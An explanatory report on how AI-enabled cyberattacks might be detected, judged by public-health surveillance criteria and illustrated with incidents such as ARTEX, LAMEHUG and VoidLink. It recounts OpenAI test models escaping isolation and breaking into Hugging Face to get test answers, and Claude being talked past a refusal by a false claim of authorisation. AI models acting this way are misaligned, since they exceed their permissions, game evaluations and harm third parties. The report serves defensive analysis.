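# How to detect AI-enabled cyberattacks early: surveillance signals and their limits

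## Why watch for AI-enabled attacks across many victims at once?

An AI-enabled attack is an intrusion, or an attempt at one, in which an AI model does part of the work. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system or network. Some intruders want to copy data to sell, others scramble files and demand a ransom, and others, often working for governments, want to stay inside unnoticed for as long as they can. People broke into networks for decades before language models existed, and current attacks mostly reuse their methods.

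The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI published that February, describes a typical attack as a series of stages. Attackers choose a target, look for weaknesses in its software, prepare a way to exploit one, and use it to get in. They then keep their access until they have stolen or destroyed what they came for. Much of the work between these stages is reading and typing. Someone runs a scanning program, reads the output, decides which machine looks promising, writes a few lines of code, reads the error message and tries something else. A language model can do this work too, because it reads and writes text, but someone has to connect it to the programs and let it run them.

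An AI agent is a model set up to act in this way, and not only to answer questions. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets agents plan and run the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses this term in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The best-known example is ARTEX, which a pseudonymous developer published on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, describes how it works. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and has little to do after that. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph. The developer designed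 ARTEX for authorised testing, in which the owner of a network asks someone to attack it and report the holes. Within weeks of the release, criminals and more targeted intruders were also using it.

AI's share of the work in cyberattacks has grown quickly. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known real attack that an AI had carried out from start to finish. In the nearest case, reported by an AI company in November 2025, the intruders automated 80 to 90% of the effort and stepped in only at critical decisions. By November 2026, Cisco Talos had seen frameworks automate every stage of an attack. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, cites Canadian officials as saying that in some incidents attackers took less than three hours between choosing a target and gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. According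 to CISA, the frameworks change only how fast attackers work and how many organisations they can try, while the methods and the weaknesses they target stay the same.

### Whose computer runs the model

ARTEX works with different language models, and the operator's choice among them decides who is in a position to notice.

One option for attackers is to rent a model from a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and takes customers' requests over the internet. Every instruction and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can keep a log, notice that a customer wants help with a break-in, and close the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, caught the campaign it reported in November 2025 because it happened on Anthropic's own platform. Egan and Nie (2026) recount in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* that Chinese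 attackers got around the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and aimed it at 30 companies and government agencies around the world.

An attacker can instead download an open-weight model. The maker of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The requests stay on that hardware, so the maker can't see them and has no account to close. A well-resourced attacker can also alter the weights to remove the model's refusals. In February, Egan and Nie wrote that the leading Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the frontier.

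Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the low cost of recent attacks to frameworks combined with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). (An API is the channel through which software sends requests to a provider's model.) A provider may still see the requests that come through a reseller, but it will have a harder time identifying who is behind them. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay comparing sources of evidence on such attacks, also raises the possibility of attackers dividing the work among several providers, which would leave each with only a fragment.

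### Stopping one attack, and knowing that attacks are spreading

Defence means one organisation stopping one attack, and during the attack it hardly matters whether a person or a model is behind it. If a hospital's security staff see a burst of login attempts at three in the morning, they block the traffic, reset the passwords and close the hole in either case. Official advice supports this. Martin reports that good ordinary practice can prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen, and the measures CISA urges, such as updating software promptly and exposing fewer machines to the internet, were sensible long before ARTEX.

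A sceptic could fairly ask why anyone should spend effort finding out whether an AI took part in an attack if the remedy is the same either way.

Some decisions about cyberattacks are not any single victim's to make, and the people who make them need to know when a new kind of attack has appeared, how common it is and whether it is growing. People in public health call this kind of work surveillance. They mean the continuous collection and analysis of data about events so that someone can act, not spying on individuals. A health department with reports from many doctors can notice that far more people than usual have the same cough this week, which a doctor treating one patient cannot.

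In the campaign against 30 organisations, each target could at best see an intruder in its own network. Anthropic linked the separate break-ins into one campaign using what it could see from its servers. Individual countries also see only part of the activity. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, notes that Swiss, Italian and German alerts appeared alongside the American one, each describing familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further. A hospital in Bern could not detect this wider pattern from its own records.

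Surveillance also affects what counts as good defence, so the sceptic's premise is only partly true. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public announcement of 5 December, advises organisations to let software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review the action afterwards. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general; an executive order prescribes the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.) A hospital that follows this advice accepts that the software will sometimes disconnect a healthy system. That risk is worthwhile if intruders need only an hour or two to do damage, but not if they need days. The hospital probably can't tell from its own history how fast intruders work, since it may not have had a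 recent break-in.

### Who would use the information

Watching many victims at once is most immediately useful for issuing warnings. The FBI used its own investigations and the reports it had received to describe how ARTEX activity differs from that of other AI-driven tools, so that defenders know what to look for. Such warnings will be late or incomplete if the reports behind them are.

A provider or a government may also want to tighten access to a particular model. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of a model found to have helped substantially in many attacks: a government could then require stronger safeguards or limit who may use it. But finding a weakness to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so these limits can also affect defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models which refuse security questions too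 readily hamper defenders' work. Laboratory tests can establish what a model is able to do, but a decision to restrict access should also rest on how often attackers actually choose it and whether they would have managed without it, which such tests cannot show.

Watching for attacks across many victims can also help organisations decide how to spend money on defence. If AI mainly makes fraudulent emails more convincing, to use the essay's example, an organisation should spend on staff training and email filters. If AI mainly shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation, spending on faster repairs does more good. These could both be true, and nobody can work out the proportions from first principles.

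Legislators face the same problem on a larger scale. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, offers policymakers 16 options, including better sharing of threat information. It illustrates the danger with two attacks. In one, a low-skilled intruder used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. In the other, a group used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Both examples come from industry reporting and show that such attacks happen, but legislators would need a different kind of evidence to know whether they happen ten times a year or ten thousand.

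### Four places to look

A signal, in what follows, is any stream of data from which someone might recognise AI-enabled attacks. Four kinds are available.

The most plentiful signal is telemetry, the records that computers, networks and security software automatically produce about what happens on them. Investigators can search these logs for traces of an AI agent, such as work done faster than a human could sustain. Researchers can also scan the public internet for servers that run AI agent frameworks. Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of one such framework, PentAGI.

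A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users. Its owner puts it online and studies whoever attacks it. Some researchers hope to design honeypots that draw out signs that an attacker is an AI agent.

The third signal comes from AI companies' logs of what customers asked their models to do. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* rates these logs as the clearest and most detailed evidence, but notes that the companies publish findings only when it suits them.

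Incident databases collect individual cases after they happen, usually from public accounts. Some laws also require victims to report incidents to a government, and these reports can include cases that would otherwise never become public.

### What the US government could not tell in February

In February 2026, Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the US government "has no systematic way" to identify whether an attack drew on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Their reasoning starts from the campaign Anthropic discovered. Anthropic could see it because the attackers had used Anthropic's model, but it cannot see activity on other companies' platforms, and nobody can see how an open-weight model is used on a private machine. Egan and Nie expected the vast majority of AI-enabled attacks to fall outside anyone's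 view.

Egan and Nie add that it takes a long time to work out why a computer system failed, even when AI isn't involved. When Australia's first online census crashed within hours of its launch in 2016, officials and the public suspected a sophisticated foreign operation. Investigators took months to find that the system was poorly built and had failed under an amateur attack. A government that misjudges the cause may spend months preparing for the wrong opponent.

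Their article argues for a new review board to investigate such incidents, so a bleak diagnosis serves their case, and the article predates ARTEX. Part of the diagnosis is now out of date, since CISA names five frameworks that it has observed attackers using and so must have some means of recognising them. But recognising known tools in the incidents that reach an agency falls far short of systematic knowledge. The alert refers to "numerous incidents" without giving a count, and Greig writes that a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how many federal agencies the attacks had affected. Martin's account of the NCSC's "marked rise" since September also gives no published figure. As late as November, experts whom the GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge. The diagnosis still looks right in a narrower form, which is that officials can identify some AI-enabled attacks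 but cannot say what fraction of the total they are seeing.

Each of the four signals might fill part of that gap, and each can be judged by how late it arrives, how often its alarms are right, how many attacks it misses, and how far it lets anyone trace an attack. Lateness matters because some attackers have needed less than three hours, while organisations reportedly take eight months on average to find and contain a breach. Alarms can be wrong because testers and attackers use the same frameworks, so a burst of automated traffic may come from a tester whom the owner has hired. Signals can also miss many attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. Tracing an attack means establishing whether an AI took part, which model it was, and who directed it. Signs that ARTEX ran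 an intrusion are good evidence that an AI took part, but they don't identify the model or the person directing it, because ARTEX works with different models and anyone can download it.

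## How does public health judge whether a surveillance system works?

Three of these four tests (for lateness, false alarms and missed cases) come from public health, where officials have long had to decide which surveillance systems are worth funding. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published guidelines for these decisions in 1988, and German, Lee and colleagues rewrote them in *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001). In their definition of surveillance, the data are "for use in public health action".

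Under the guidelines, a surveillance system is useful if it helps to prevent or control what it tracks. It might detect cases early enough to treat them, show how much harm a disease does, reveal a trend, or help officials judge whether a control programme works, and doing any one of these well can be enough. Evaluators should therefore find out who used the data and what they did with it. A crude count of AI-enabled attacks would meet this standard if it led CISA to warn hospitals a week earlier, but a meticulous database that nobody acts on would not.

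### Nine attributes

German and colleagues list nine attributes that affect how useful a surveillance system is: simplicity, flexibility, data quality, acceptability, sensitivity, predictive value, representativeness, timeliness and stability. They don't expect any system to do well on all nine and advise evaluators to focus on those that matter most for the system's purpose.

Timeliness is the speed with which information passes from one step to the next, from the start of an illness to the protective action. A later CDC framework splits this delay into ten milestones. In one study of *Shigella*, a bacterial infection of the gut, health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. The speed needed depends on what officials can still do. If an attack takes three hours, no national system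 will warn the first victim in time, but a warning after two days could still protect later targets. For harms that develop slowly, the guidelines put less weight on finding cases quickly and more on knowing who has been exposed, for example by measuring lead in children's blood. An agency could similarly track how many organisations run software with a known weakness, and act before anyone breaks in.

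A representative system records cases that resemble all the cases that occur, in their timing, their location and the kind of people affected. AI companies' logs can't be representative of all AI-enabled attacks, because they leave out attackers who run open-weight models privately. Comparing risks between groups also requires a denominator, which epidemiologists usually take from a census, but cybersecurity has no census. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) point out in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* that specialists haven't agreed whether the population consists of users, devices, accounts, networks or organisations. Shostack, Camp and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons for Cybersecurity from the American Public Health System* that nobody knows how many computers are in active use. So if hospitals report fifty attacks and schools report ten, hospitals aren't necessarily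 at greater risk.

Data quality means the records are complete and correct. An easy first check is to count how many answers on the reporting forms are blank or "unknown". A form that asked victims whether AI was involved would probably collect many of these, because victims often can't say how the intruder got in. Shostack and colleagues suggest recording how often the method of attack is unknown, and why, because that is also useful to know.

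Acceptability is the willingness of people and organisations to take part. It depends on how much work reporting involves, whether the information stays confidential, and whether contributors get anything back. *Malware and Disease* (Smith 2016), which compares cybersecurity and public health using interviews and archives, reports the complaint that information goes into the CDC and doesn't come back. Security experts make much the same complaint about intelligence agencies.

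The other three attributes concern how the system runs. A simple system has few steps and a case definition that is easy to apply. A flexible system can take on something new without much extra money or staff, and the guidelines recommend judging this by how it handled a past change. ARTEX would make a good test case because criminals were using it within weeks of its release, so a list of known frameworks that takes a year to revise would be of little help. A stable system works reliably and is available when people need it, which may not be true of a database with one unpaid maintainer.

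### Missed cases and false alarms

Sensitivity and predictive value, the two remaining attributes, have exact definitions. Every event that a system examines either is a real case or isn't, and the system either raises an alarm or doesn't. That leaves four possibilities, which epidemiologists set out in a two-by-two table. Here it is for a system that looks for AI-enabled attacks:

| | AI-enabled attack | Anything else |
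|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | A (correct alarms) | B (false alarms) |
| **No alarm** | C (missed attacks) | D (correctly passed over) |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects. The real cases are all in the left-hand column, so there are A + C of them, and the system found A:

sensitivity = A / (A + C)

Predictive value is the share of alarms that are real cases. The alarms are all in the top row, so there are A + B of them, and A are correct:

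predictive value = A / (A + B)

Suppose an agency examines 1,000 intrusions, 100 of which were carried out by AI agents. (These numbers are invented, and a real agency wouldn't know how many were carried out by AI agents.) Its software raises an alarm whenever an intruder issues commands faster than a threshold speed. With a high threshold, it raises 50 alarms, of which 40 are correct. Sensitivity is 40/100, or 40%, and predictive value is 40/50, or 80%. The agency lowers the threshold to catch more of the 60 attacks it missed. Now it gets 200 alarms, of which 80 are correct. Sensitivity has doubled to 80/100, or 80%, but predictive value has halved to 80/200, or 40%.

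The high threshold picked out the most obvious agents. At somewhat lower speeds there are more agents but also many ordinary scripts, which are programs that run a fixed list of commands, so only 40 of the 150 additional alarms were correct. Predictive value falls whenever the newly flagged events contain a smaller share of real cases than those already flagged. This usually happens, because people who design an alarm start with the clearest signs.

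A system can, however, improve on one measure without losing on the other if it gains a new type of data or a better method of analysis, as Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues observe in *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (2004), a supplement to the CDC guidelines. The agency in the example could look for traces of known frameworks as well as for speed, which would help it tell agents from scripts. If its data and method stay the same, it has to decide which mistake is worse. A false alarm takes up investigators' time, and repeated false alarms may lead staff to ignore a real one. Buehler and colleagues don't recommend a fixed balance, because the threat, the value of finding it early and the number of available investigators all change.

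They also use a third ratio, D / (C + D), the share of events without an alarm that are not cases. Officials rely on it when they reassure the public that nothing is happening, but it can be badly misleading when most events are not cases. At the high threshold, the invented agency raised no alarm over 950 intrusions, 890 of which did not involve an AI agent. It could truthfully announce that it was right 94% of the time when it raised no alarm, even though it had missed 60% of the attacks it was looking for. Buehler and colleagues accept reassurance as a purpose only where a system has been shown to be able to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out.

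An agency can fill in the top row of the table by investigating its own alarms. Its records don't include the attacks it missed (C), so it needs a second source of information to estimate sensitivity.

The guidelines also use "sensitivity" to mean the ability to detect outbreaks, not just individual cases. When public-health workers in Minnesota began testing the genetic subtype of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, they found that scattered cases that had looked unrelated shared a subtype, which revealed outbreaks they would otherwise have missed. Knowing which framework an intruder used might similarly help investigators link break-ins, but less reliably, since many unrelated people can download the same one.

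### Waiting for reports, or asking for them

Most disease surveillance is passive, meaning a health department waits for doctors and laboratories to send in reports. In active surveillance, its staff regularly contact them to ask for reports. Health officials in Vermont, which already had a passive system, also tried an active one in which an employee telephoned a random sample of medical practices every week.

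The guidelines use a programme in Kentucky to illustrate what active surveillance costs. In 1983, officials there asked doctors directly about cases of hepatitis A, a contagious liver infection. They spent $3,764 on staff and $535 on telephone calls, or $4,299 in all. They found nine cases that the passive system would have missed and, by giving preventive treatment to those patients' contacts, prevented an estimated seven more. The programme therefore cost about $480 per additional case found, or $610 per case prevented, in 1983 dollars. These figures cover only direct costs, excluding items such as follow-up laboratory tests, and the estimate of seven prevented cases comes from a very small programme.

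Finding the nine patients helped because their contacts could be offered treatment. Finding nine more AI-enabled intrusions would help in the same way only if there were someone to warn, such as other customers of the same software supplier or organisations whose passwords the intruder had stolen. Asking for reports also doesn't necessarily bring them in sooner. German and colleagues cite a controlled study in which active surveillance found more cases but was no more timely.

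Reporting of cyberattacks is mostly passive. Dykstra and Yurcik describe American incident reporting as voluntary, with inconsistent definitions and no central body that collects national figures. Some laws do require particular victims to report. In an active system, an agency might telephone a random sample of hospitals each month and ask about intrusions, including those the hospitals had thought too minor to mention. Because the sample would be random, the agency could also learn something about the hospitals it didn't call, which it can't do from volunteered reports. Internet scans, such as the one in which Cisco Talos found copies of PentAGI, are also active, but they find tools rather than victims.

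### Watching for signs before a diagnosis

Both methods depend on someone making a diagnosis. Around 2000, American health departments became interested in acting sooner, largely because they feared biological terrorism. They began syndromic surveillance, which means monitoring data that cannot identify a disease but might change early in an outbreak, such as medicine sales, school absences, ambulance records and the complaints of patients arriving at emergency departments. Positive laboratory results belong to traditional case reporting, but a sudden rise in the number of tests doctors order is a syndromic indicator, available before any results.

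One of the earlier systems, described in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, grew partly out of work at Johns Hopkins University that combined data on emergency-department visits, doctors' appointments, medicine sales and school absences. *Evaluation Challenges for Syndromic Surveillance* (Sosin and DeThomasis, 2004) reports that about 100 US state and local health jurisdictions were running some form of syndromic surveillance by 2003.

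When Buehler and colleagues wrote their framework, nobody had established that surveillance systems were useful for detecting outbreaks early, yet health departments were already paying to investigate false alarms. Sosin and DeThomasis reviewed 99 abstracts submitted to a national conference on the subject in 2003. Of the 35 presented as evaluations of a system, about a third contained no data, and only a fifth mentioned timeliness, even though the systems were meant to give early warning. None estimated whether early detection had improved anyone's health. Conference abstracts are short, however, and these were not a representative sample.

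Later studies gave better evidence about the speed of detection than about its benefits. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006), in *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, reviewed 63 evaluations and found no standard method, partly because researchers disagreed on what counted as an outbreak. Some used a numerical threshold, some relied on expert judgement and some added simulated outbreaks to real data. In a study of meningitis in Africa, detection methods performed differently depending on whether the threshold was 70 or 100 cases per 100,000 people in a year.

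In the 2007–08 flu season, Google and the CDC developed a system that estimated flu-like illness from web searches. The review *Biosurveillance* reports that the system's estimates were available after one day, compared with 7 to 14 days for the CDC's own reports, and came close to the CDC's figures for the mid-Atlantic states. But in the winter of 2012–13 the estimates ran far above the CDC's, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. The reliability of this kind of indicator depends on how closely it tracks the disease, and people may search for flu symptoms because they are ill or because flu is in the news.

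Unusually fast activity on a network is also a syndromic indicator, and it has the same weakness. It will become less informative as more organisations give routine work to their own AI agents, because normal activity will be faster.

Some syndromes are much more specific. Sudden limp paralysis in a child is uncommon and serious, so health workers treat every case as possible polio and investigate it at once. The diseases a terrorist might spread begin with fever and aches, as many harmless ones do, so Buehler and colleagues don't expect syndromic systems to catch single cases. A burst of rapid login attempts is nonspecific, like the fever. The distinctive traces of a known framework are closer to the paralysis, and a single instance may justify an investigation.

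### Does the comparison with disease hold?

People have long wanted to copy the CDC for cybersecurity. Smith's account begins in November 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet, which was then very small. In response, the US military's research agency funded a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the handling of such incidents, but gave it no authority over anyone. A decade later, a directive from President Clinton proposed a single national centre for sharing information, possibly modelled in part on the CDC. It was never built, and individual industries set up at least 19 separate centres instead. Smith blames this on politics more than technology, because the internet grew up when Americans did not want new government agencies.

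Interest in cyber public health has revived in the last few years. Participants at CyberGreen's *Inaugural Workshop on Cyber Public Health* (2024) wanted to measure the health of whole populations of computers, not just study particular attackers and defenders. Shostack and colleagues call for a Bureau of Cyber Public Health Statistics, and see a regular bulletin like the CDC's weekly report as one sign of success. Dykstra and Yurcik go further and propose a national Cyber Public Health System. Their main evidence is the 30 years that Americans have gained in life expectancy since 1900, most of which they credit to public health. But clean water and vaccines account for much of that gain, and it isn't obvious how much would have come from better counting alone.

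Other writers distrust the comparison. Betz and Stevens (2013), in *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, argue that people come to treat metaphors as premises and base decisions on them. Baines (2023), in a lecture on the language of computer viruses, links talk of infection to the tendency of some governments and security companies to describe cybercrime as a catastrophe. Before writing the 2026 proposal, Dykstra also warned that analogies in this field often omit or overgeneralise important details.

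These are good reasons to be careful with words like "epidemic", but they are weaker objections to using the CDC's criteria, which don't require the harm to be an infection. German and colleagues apply the criteria to injuries and toxic exposures as well as infections, and cite evaluations of systems that track gunshot wounds in Missouri and Colorado. Gunshot wounds aren't contagious in the way that measles is, and many result from one person's decision to harm another, but a system's sensitivity is still the share of actual cases it detects, A/(A+C).

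The comparison works best for under-reporting. A case of disease enters the statistics only if the patient seeks care, the doctor recognises the illness and someone reports it. An AI-enabled attack has to pass through similar stages: the victim must notice the intrusion, an investigator must recognise the AI's part in it, and one of them must report it. The losses multiply, so if half the cases got through each stage, only one in eight would reach the statistics. Each stage also adds delay. Public health has long experience of looking for very rare events too, and it is discouraging. Buehler and colleagues expect the predictive value of bioterrorism alarms to stay near zero as long as attacks remain extremely unlikely.

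Surveillance works less well once attackers know that someone is watching. *Human Adversaries*, by the security blogger scriptjunkie (2016), groups information security with war, espionage and football because the opponent is intelligent and tries to deceive. It groups the fight against polio with bridge-building, which has no such opponent. *Public Cybersecurity and Rationalizing Information Sharing* (Schneider, Sedenberg and Mulligan, 2016) replies that germs adapt too, for example by becoming resistant to antibiotics, and that protection works whatever the attacker intends. A condom stops HIV even if the other person means to pass it on, just as patching a vulnerability stops an automated attack on it.

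That is a good answer for prevention but not for surveillance, because a repair removes the hole, while a detector only recognises a particular sign, which an attacker may be able to change. A virus can mutate by chance so that a test misses it, but someone who reads a public warning about ARTEX can alter the software on purpose. If enough people do so, sensitivity will drop without any visible change in the system, and officials may mistake the falling count for a fall in attacks. Flexibility therefore matters more here than it does for most diseases, and publishing the signs of an attack can do harm that publishing the symptoms of measles doesn't. The amount of harm depends on how many attackers adapt, and those who download a ready-made tool because they lack skill may not. Schneider and colleagues recommend evaluating each borrowed method before adopting it.

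Public health has also struggled with underreporting, as cybersecurity does when victims stay silent. Smith recounts that many American doctors once opposed disease reporting as unpaid work and a threat to their authority. Around 1900, health officials won them over by promising not to interfere in the treatment of private patients. Governments have also resisted reporting outbreaks of SARS and bird flu, possibly to protect trade and travel. But doctors report other people's illnesses, and state law requires them to, whereas a company that reports a break-in reveals its own failure, and an AI provider that reports misuse reveals that its product helped a criminal. Security companies can have the opposite motive, since alarming stories help to sell protection. Published cases may therefore be too few in some areas and overdramatised in others.

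The most serious difference is that nobody has a laboratory test for AI involvement. A doctor who suspects measles can send a sample to a laboratory, and the result doesn't depend on the doctor's guess. Dykstra and Yurcik say cybersecurity has an advantage because investigators can take a compromised machine apart and then restore it. This helps them learn how an intruder got in, but the commands left on the machine may look the same whether a person, a script or a language model chose them. A provider's logs can confirm AI involvement if the attacker rented a model and someone can match the logs to the break-in. Otherwise, an investigator who follows up an alarm may be unable to say whether it belongs under A or B, and the predictive value then depends on how the agency classifies the doubtful cases.

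## What should count as a case, and can anyone prove that an AI took part?

Epidemiologists handle doubtful cases by writing down in advance what counts as a case. This case definition usually has grades. A child with a fever and a rash might be a suspected case of measles, then a confirmed one if a laboratory test is positive. A definition can be a little arbitrary and still be useful, provided everyone applies the same one.

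AI-enabled attacks have no agreed definition. In *A double-edged bleeding edge*, its classification of AI threats, the security company Sophos imagines a headline announcing that AI-related incidents are up 300%. Sophos argues that the figure would be meaningless if it combined fraudulent emails written by a chatbot with programming assistants that installed tampered software. A criminal uses AI to write the emails but exploits an AI product in the second case, so only the emails could be part of an AI-enabled attack. Even that category is wide, because a model might write one email or do nearly all the work of an attack.

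### How much of the work did the AI do?

At the low end of AI involvement, someone asks a model to write an email, research a target or produce some code, then carries out the attack without it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with an exploit that "we believe was developed with AI", for a weakness unknown to the software's maker. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. In such cases, the victim's network contains only what the model produced, because the model was used before the attack began.

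Some malware queries a model while it runs. The best-known example is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team found in emails to government officials in July 2025. Security Affairs' *LameHug* explains that the program sent built-in, plain-language descriptions of its tasks to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, and got back commands to run on the victim's computer. According to Sophos, the commands differed from one machine to the next, which made the malware harder to recognise from its code. Malware could also carry its own small model, but Sophos knew of no real example.

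An agent can also carry out several steps of an attack itself. Sophos recounts a campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which Claude Code found a way into a victim's systems, collected passwords and keys, and decided where to look next while a person supplied the overall strategy. Other operators break in themselves and leave the rest to an agent.

Finally, an AI agent can carry out an attack that no person intended. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated (OpenAI, 2026). The models got onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

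Sophos classifies attacks on a three-part scale according to who controls them. A human controls an "AI-generated" attack with some help from AI, the two share control of an "AI-augmented" one, and in an "AI-orchestrated" one the human only chooses the goal. The middle category includes malware like LAMEHUG, but also cloned voices in live fraud and the use of a model for reconnaissance. The scale has no obvious place for the Hugging Face break-in, because Sophos divides all threats into malicious use of AI and malicious targeting of AI, and OpenAI's test was neither. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) distinguishes only between AI as a development aid and AI as a working part of a live attack. This is easier to apply, but it puts LAMEHUG in the same group as an agent that runs a whole campaign.

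The catalogues that security teams already use don't help much. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a list of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK and a separate one for AI called ATLAS. Sophos points out that ATLAS concentrates on attacks against AI systems. ATT&CK has entries for ordinary steps such as stealing a password, but Anthropic found in June 2026 that it had none for a model deciding what to do next. An analyst could therefore match the November campaign to about thirty listed techniques without recording that a model was choosing the steps, which is what made the campaign unusual.

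One attack can also involve AI in more than one way. Sophos uses the same campaign against Mexican government bodies as an example of both AI-generated code and AI-orchestrated intrusion. A good record would list each role the AI played and rate the size of that role separately from the strength of the evidence, since investigators can have excellent proof that an AI did very little.

### Evidence from the attackers' own files

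The Mexican campaign, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026, is one of the best-documented cases. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* reports that a single operator got into nine government agencies. Researchers learned how the operator worked only after Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered material from servers that the attacker controlled. According to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, this material included the operator's standing instructions to Claude Code, the file that set the tool's permissions, and the project folder.

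Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, to help investigate a break-in at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. One was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, which Claude wrote and kept revising as parts of it failed. Without being asked to look for such a link, Claude also recognised that one server probably led towards the equipment that runs the water system. It tried a long list of passwords there, but none worked. OpenAI's models processed the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The only new thing Dragos found was how quickly the AI used known techniques.

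Anthropic and OpenAI largely confirmed this. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved, according to a news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the operator had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise the stolen material (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

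Files like these can contain evidence that a victim would never see. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes a later intrusion, reconstructed by Gambit, in which Claude refused to continue because the system was live and its owner hadn't clearly given permission. The operator opened a new session, claimed to have authorisation and asked again, and Claude complied. The victim's logs would have shown at most a pause in activity.

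The other important recovery concerns VoidLink, a malware framework for Linux computers that Check Point found in December 2025. Check Point Research's first report, *VoidLink*, credited it to developers highly skilled in several programming languages. The researchers then found a folder that the developer had left open to the internet, containing source code and plans for three teams working for up to 30 weeks. The plans at first seemed to suggest a large organisation, but the researchers had watched VoidLink grow much faster than planned.

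Check Point Research's second report on *VoidLink* (2026) explains this. The leaked files included some that TRAE SOLO, a commercial AI programming assistant, creates automatically, and these preserved parts of the developer's instructions. The teams were fictional. One person had probably asked the assistant to write a plan and then carry it out. The code reached 88,000 lines within about a week of the earliest plan. The researchers gave the same plans to an AI assistant and got code that resembled VoidLink's. This shows only that the plans could have produced the malware, so the assistant's own files are better evidence.

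Investigators sometimes find such material without reaching the attacker's servers. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who had about a dozen AI agents writing and testing malware inside a customer's network, with every result saved to a version history.

Gambit and Check Point both depended on access that investigators rarely get, and Check Point got it because the developer was careless. Attackers who protect their files better, or who don't leave them on a server, will be missing from the best-documented cases, so those cases are a poor guide to how AI-enabled attackers usually behave.

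### When the evidence only suggests an AI

Most investigators have to work with what the intruder left in the victim's systems. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) of the security company Sysdig describe a November 2025 intrusion into an Amazon cloud account and give several reasons to think that a language model helped.

One reason to suspect AI is the speed mentioned in Brucato and Clark's title, although a prepared script can also be fast. The intruder's code also had explanatory comments and thorough error handling, which are common in code from a model but also in code from a careful programmer. The intruder tried to enter accounts that didn't belong to the victim, including one whose number was the digits in ascending order. Brucato and Clark think a model may have made up that number, but Amazon's documentation uses it as an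 example, so a person could have copied it. One session had "claude" in its name, which anyone could have typed.

The best clue is that a script for training AI models links to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. Models often invent plausible links, and it is hard to see why a person would. But this suggests that a model wrote the script, not that a model was running the attack. The intruder also used the victim's account to call nine AI models, which shows that they were stealing access to AI but is little evidence of how they got in.

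Brucato and Clark write that the indicators "suggest" the use of language models. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, lists the same intrusion in its public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), states without qualification that the attackers used language models. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will count this one as a certain case of AI use.

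### Which model, and who directed it?

Even very good evidence that an AI took part can leave the model unidentified. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and was confident that an autonomous agent system had carried them out. It didn't know which model the system used, or even whether the model was open-weight or belonged to a provider. Five days later, OpenAI identified the models as its own. Its security team had noticed the unusual activity on OpenAI's side.

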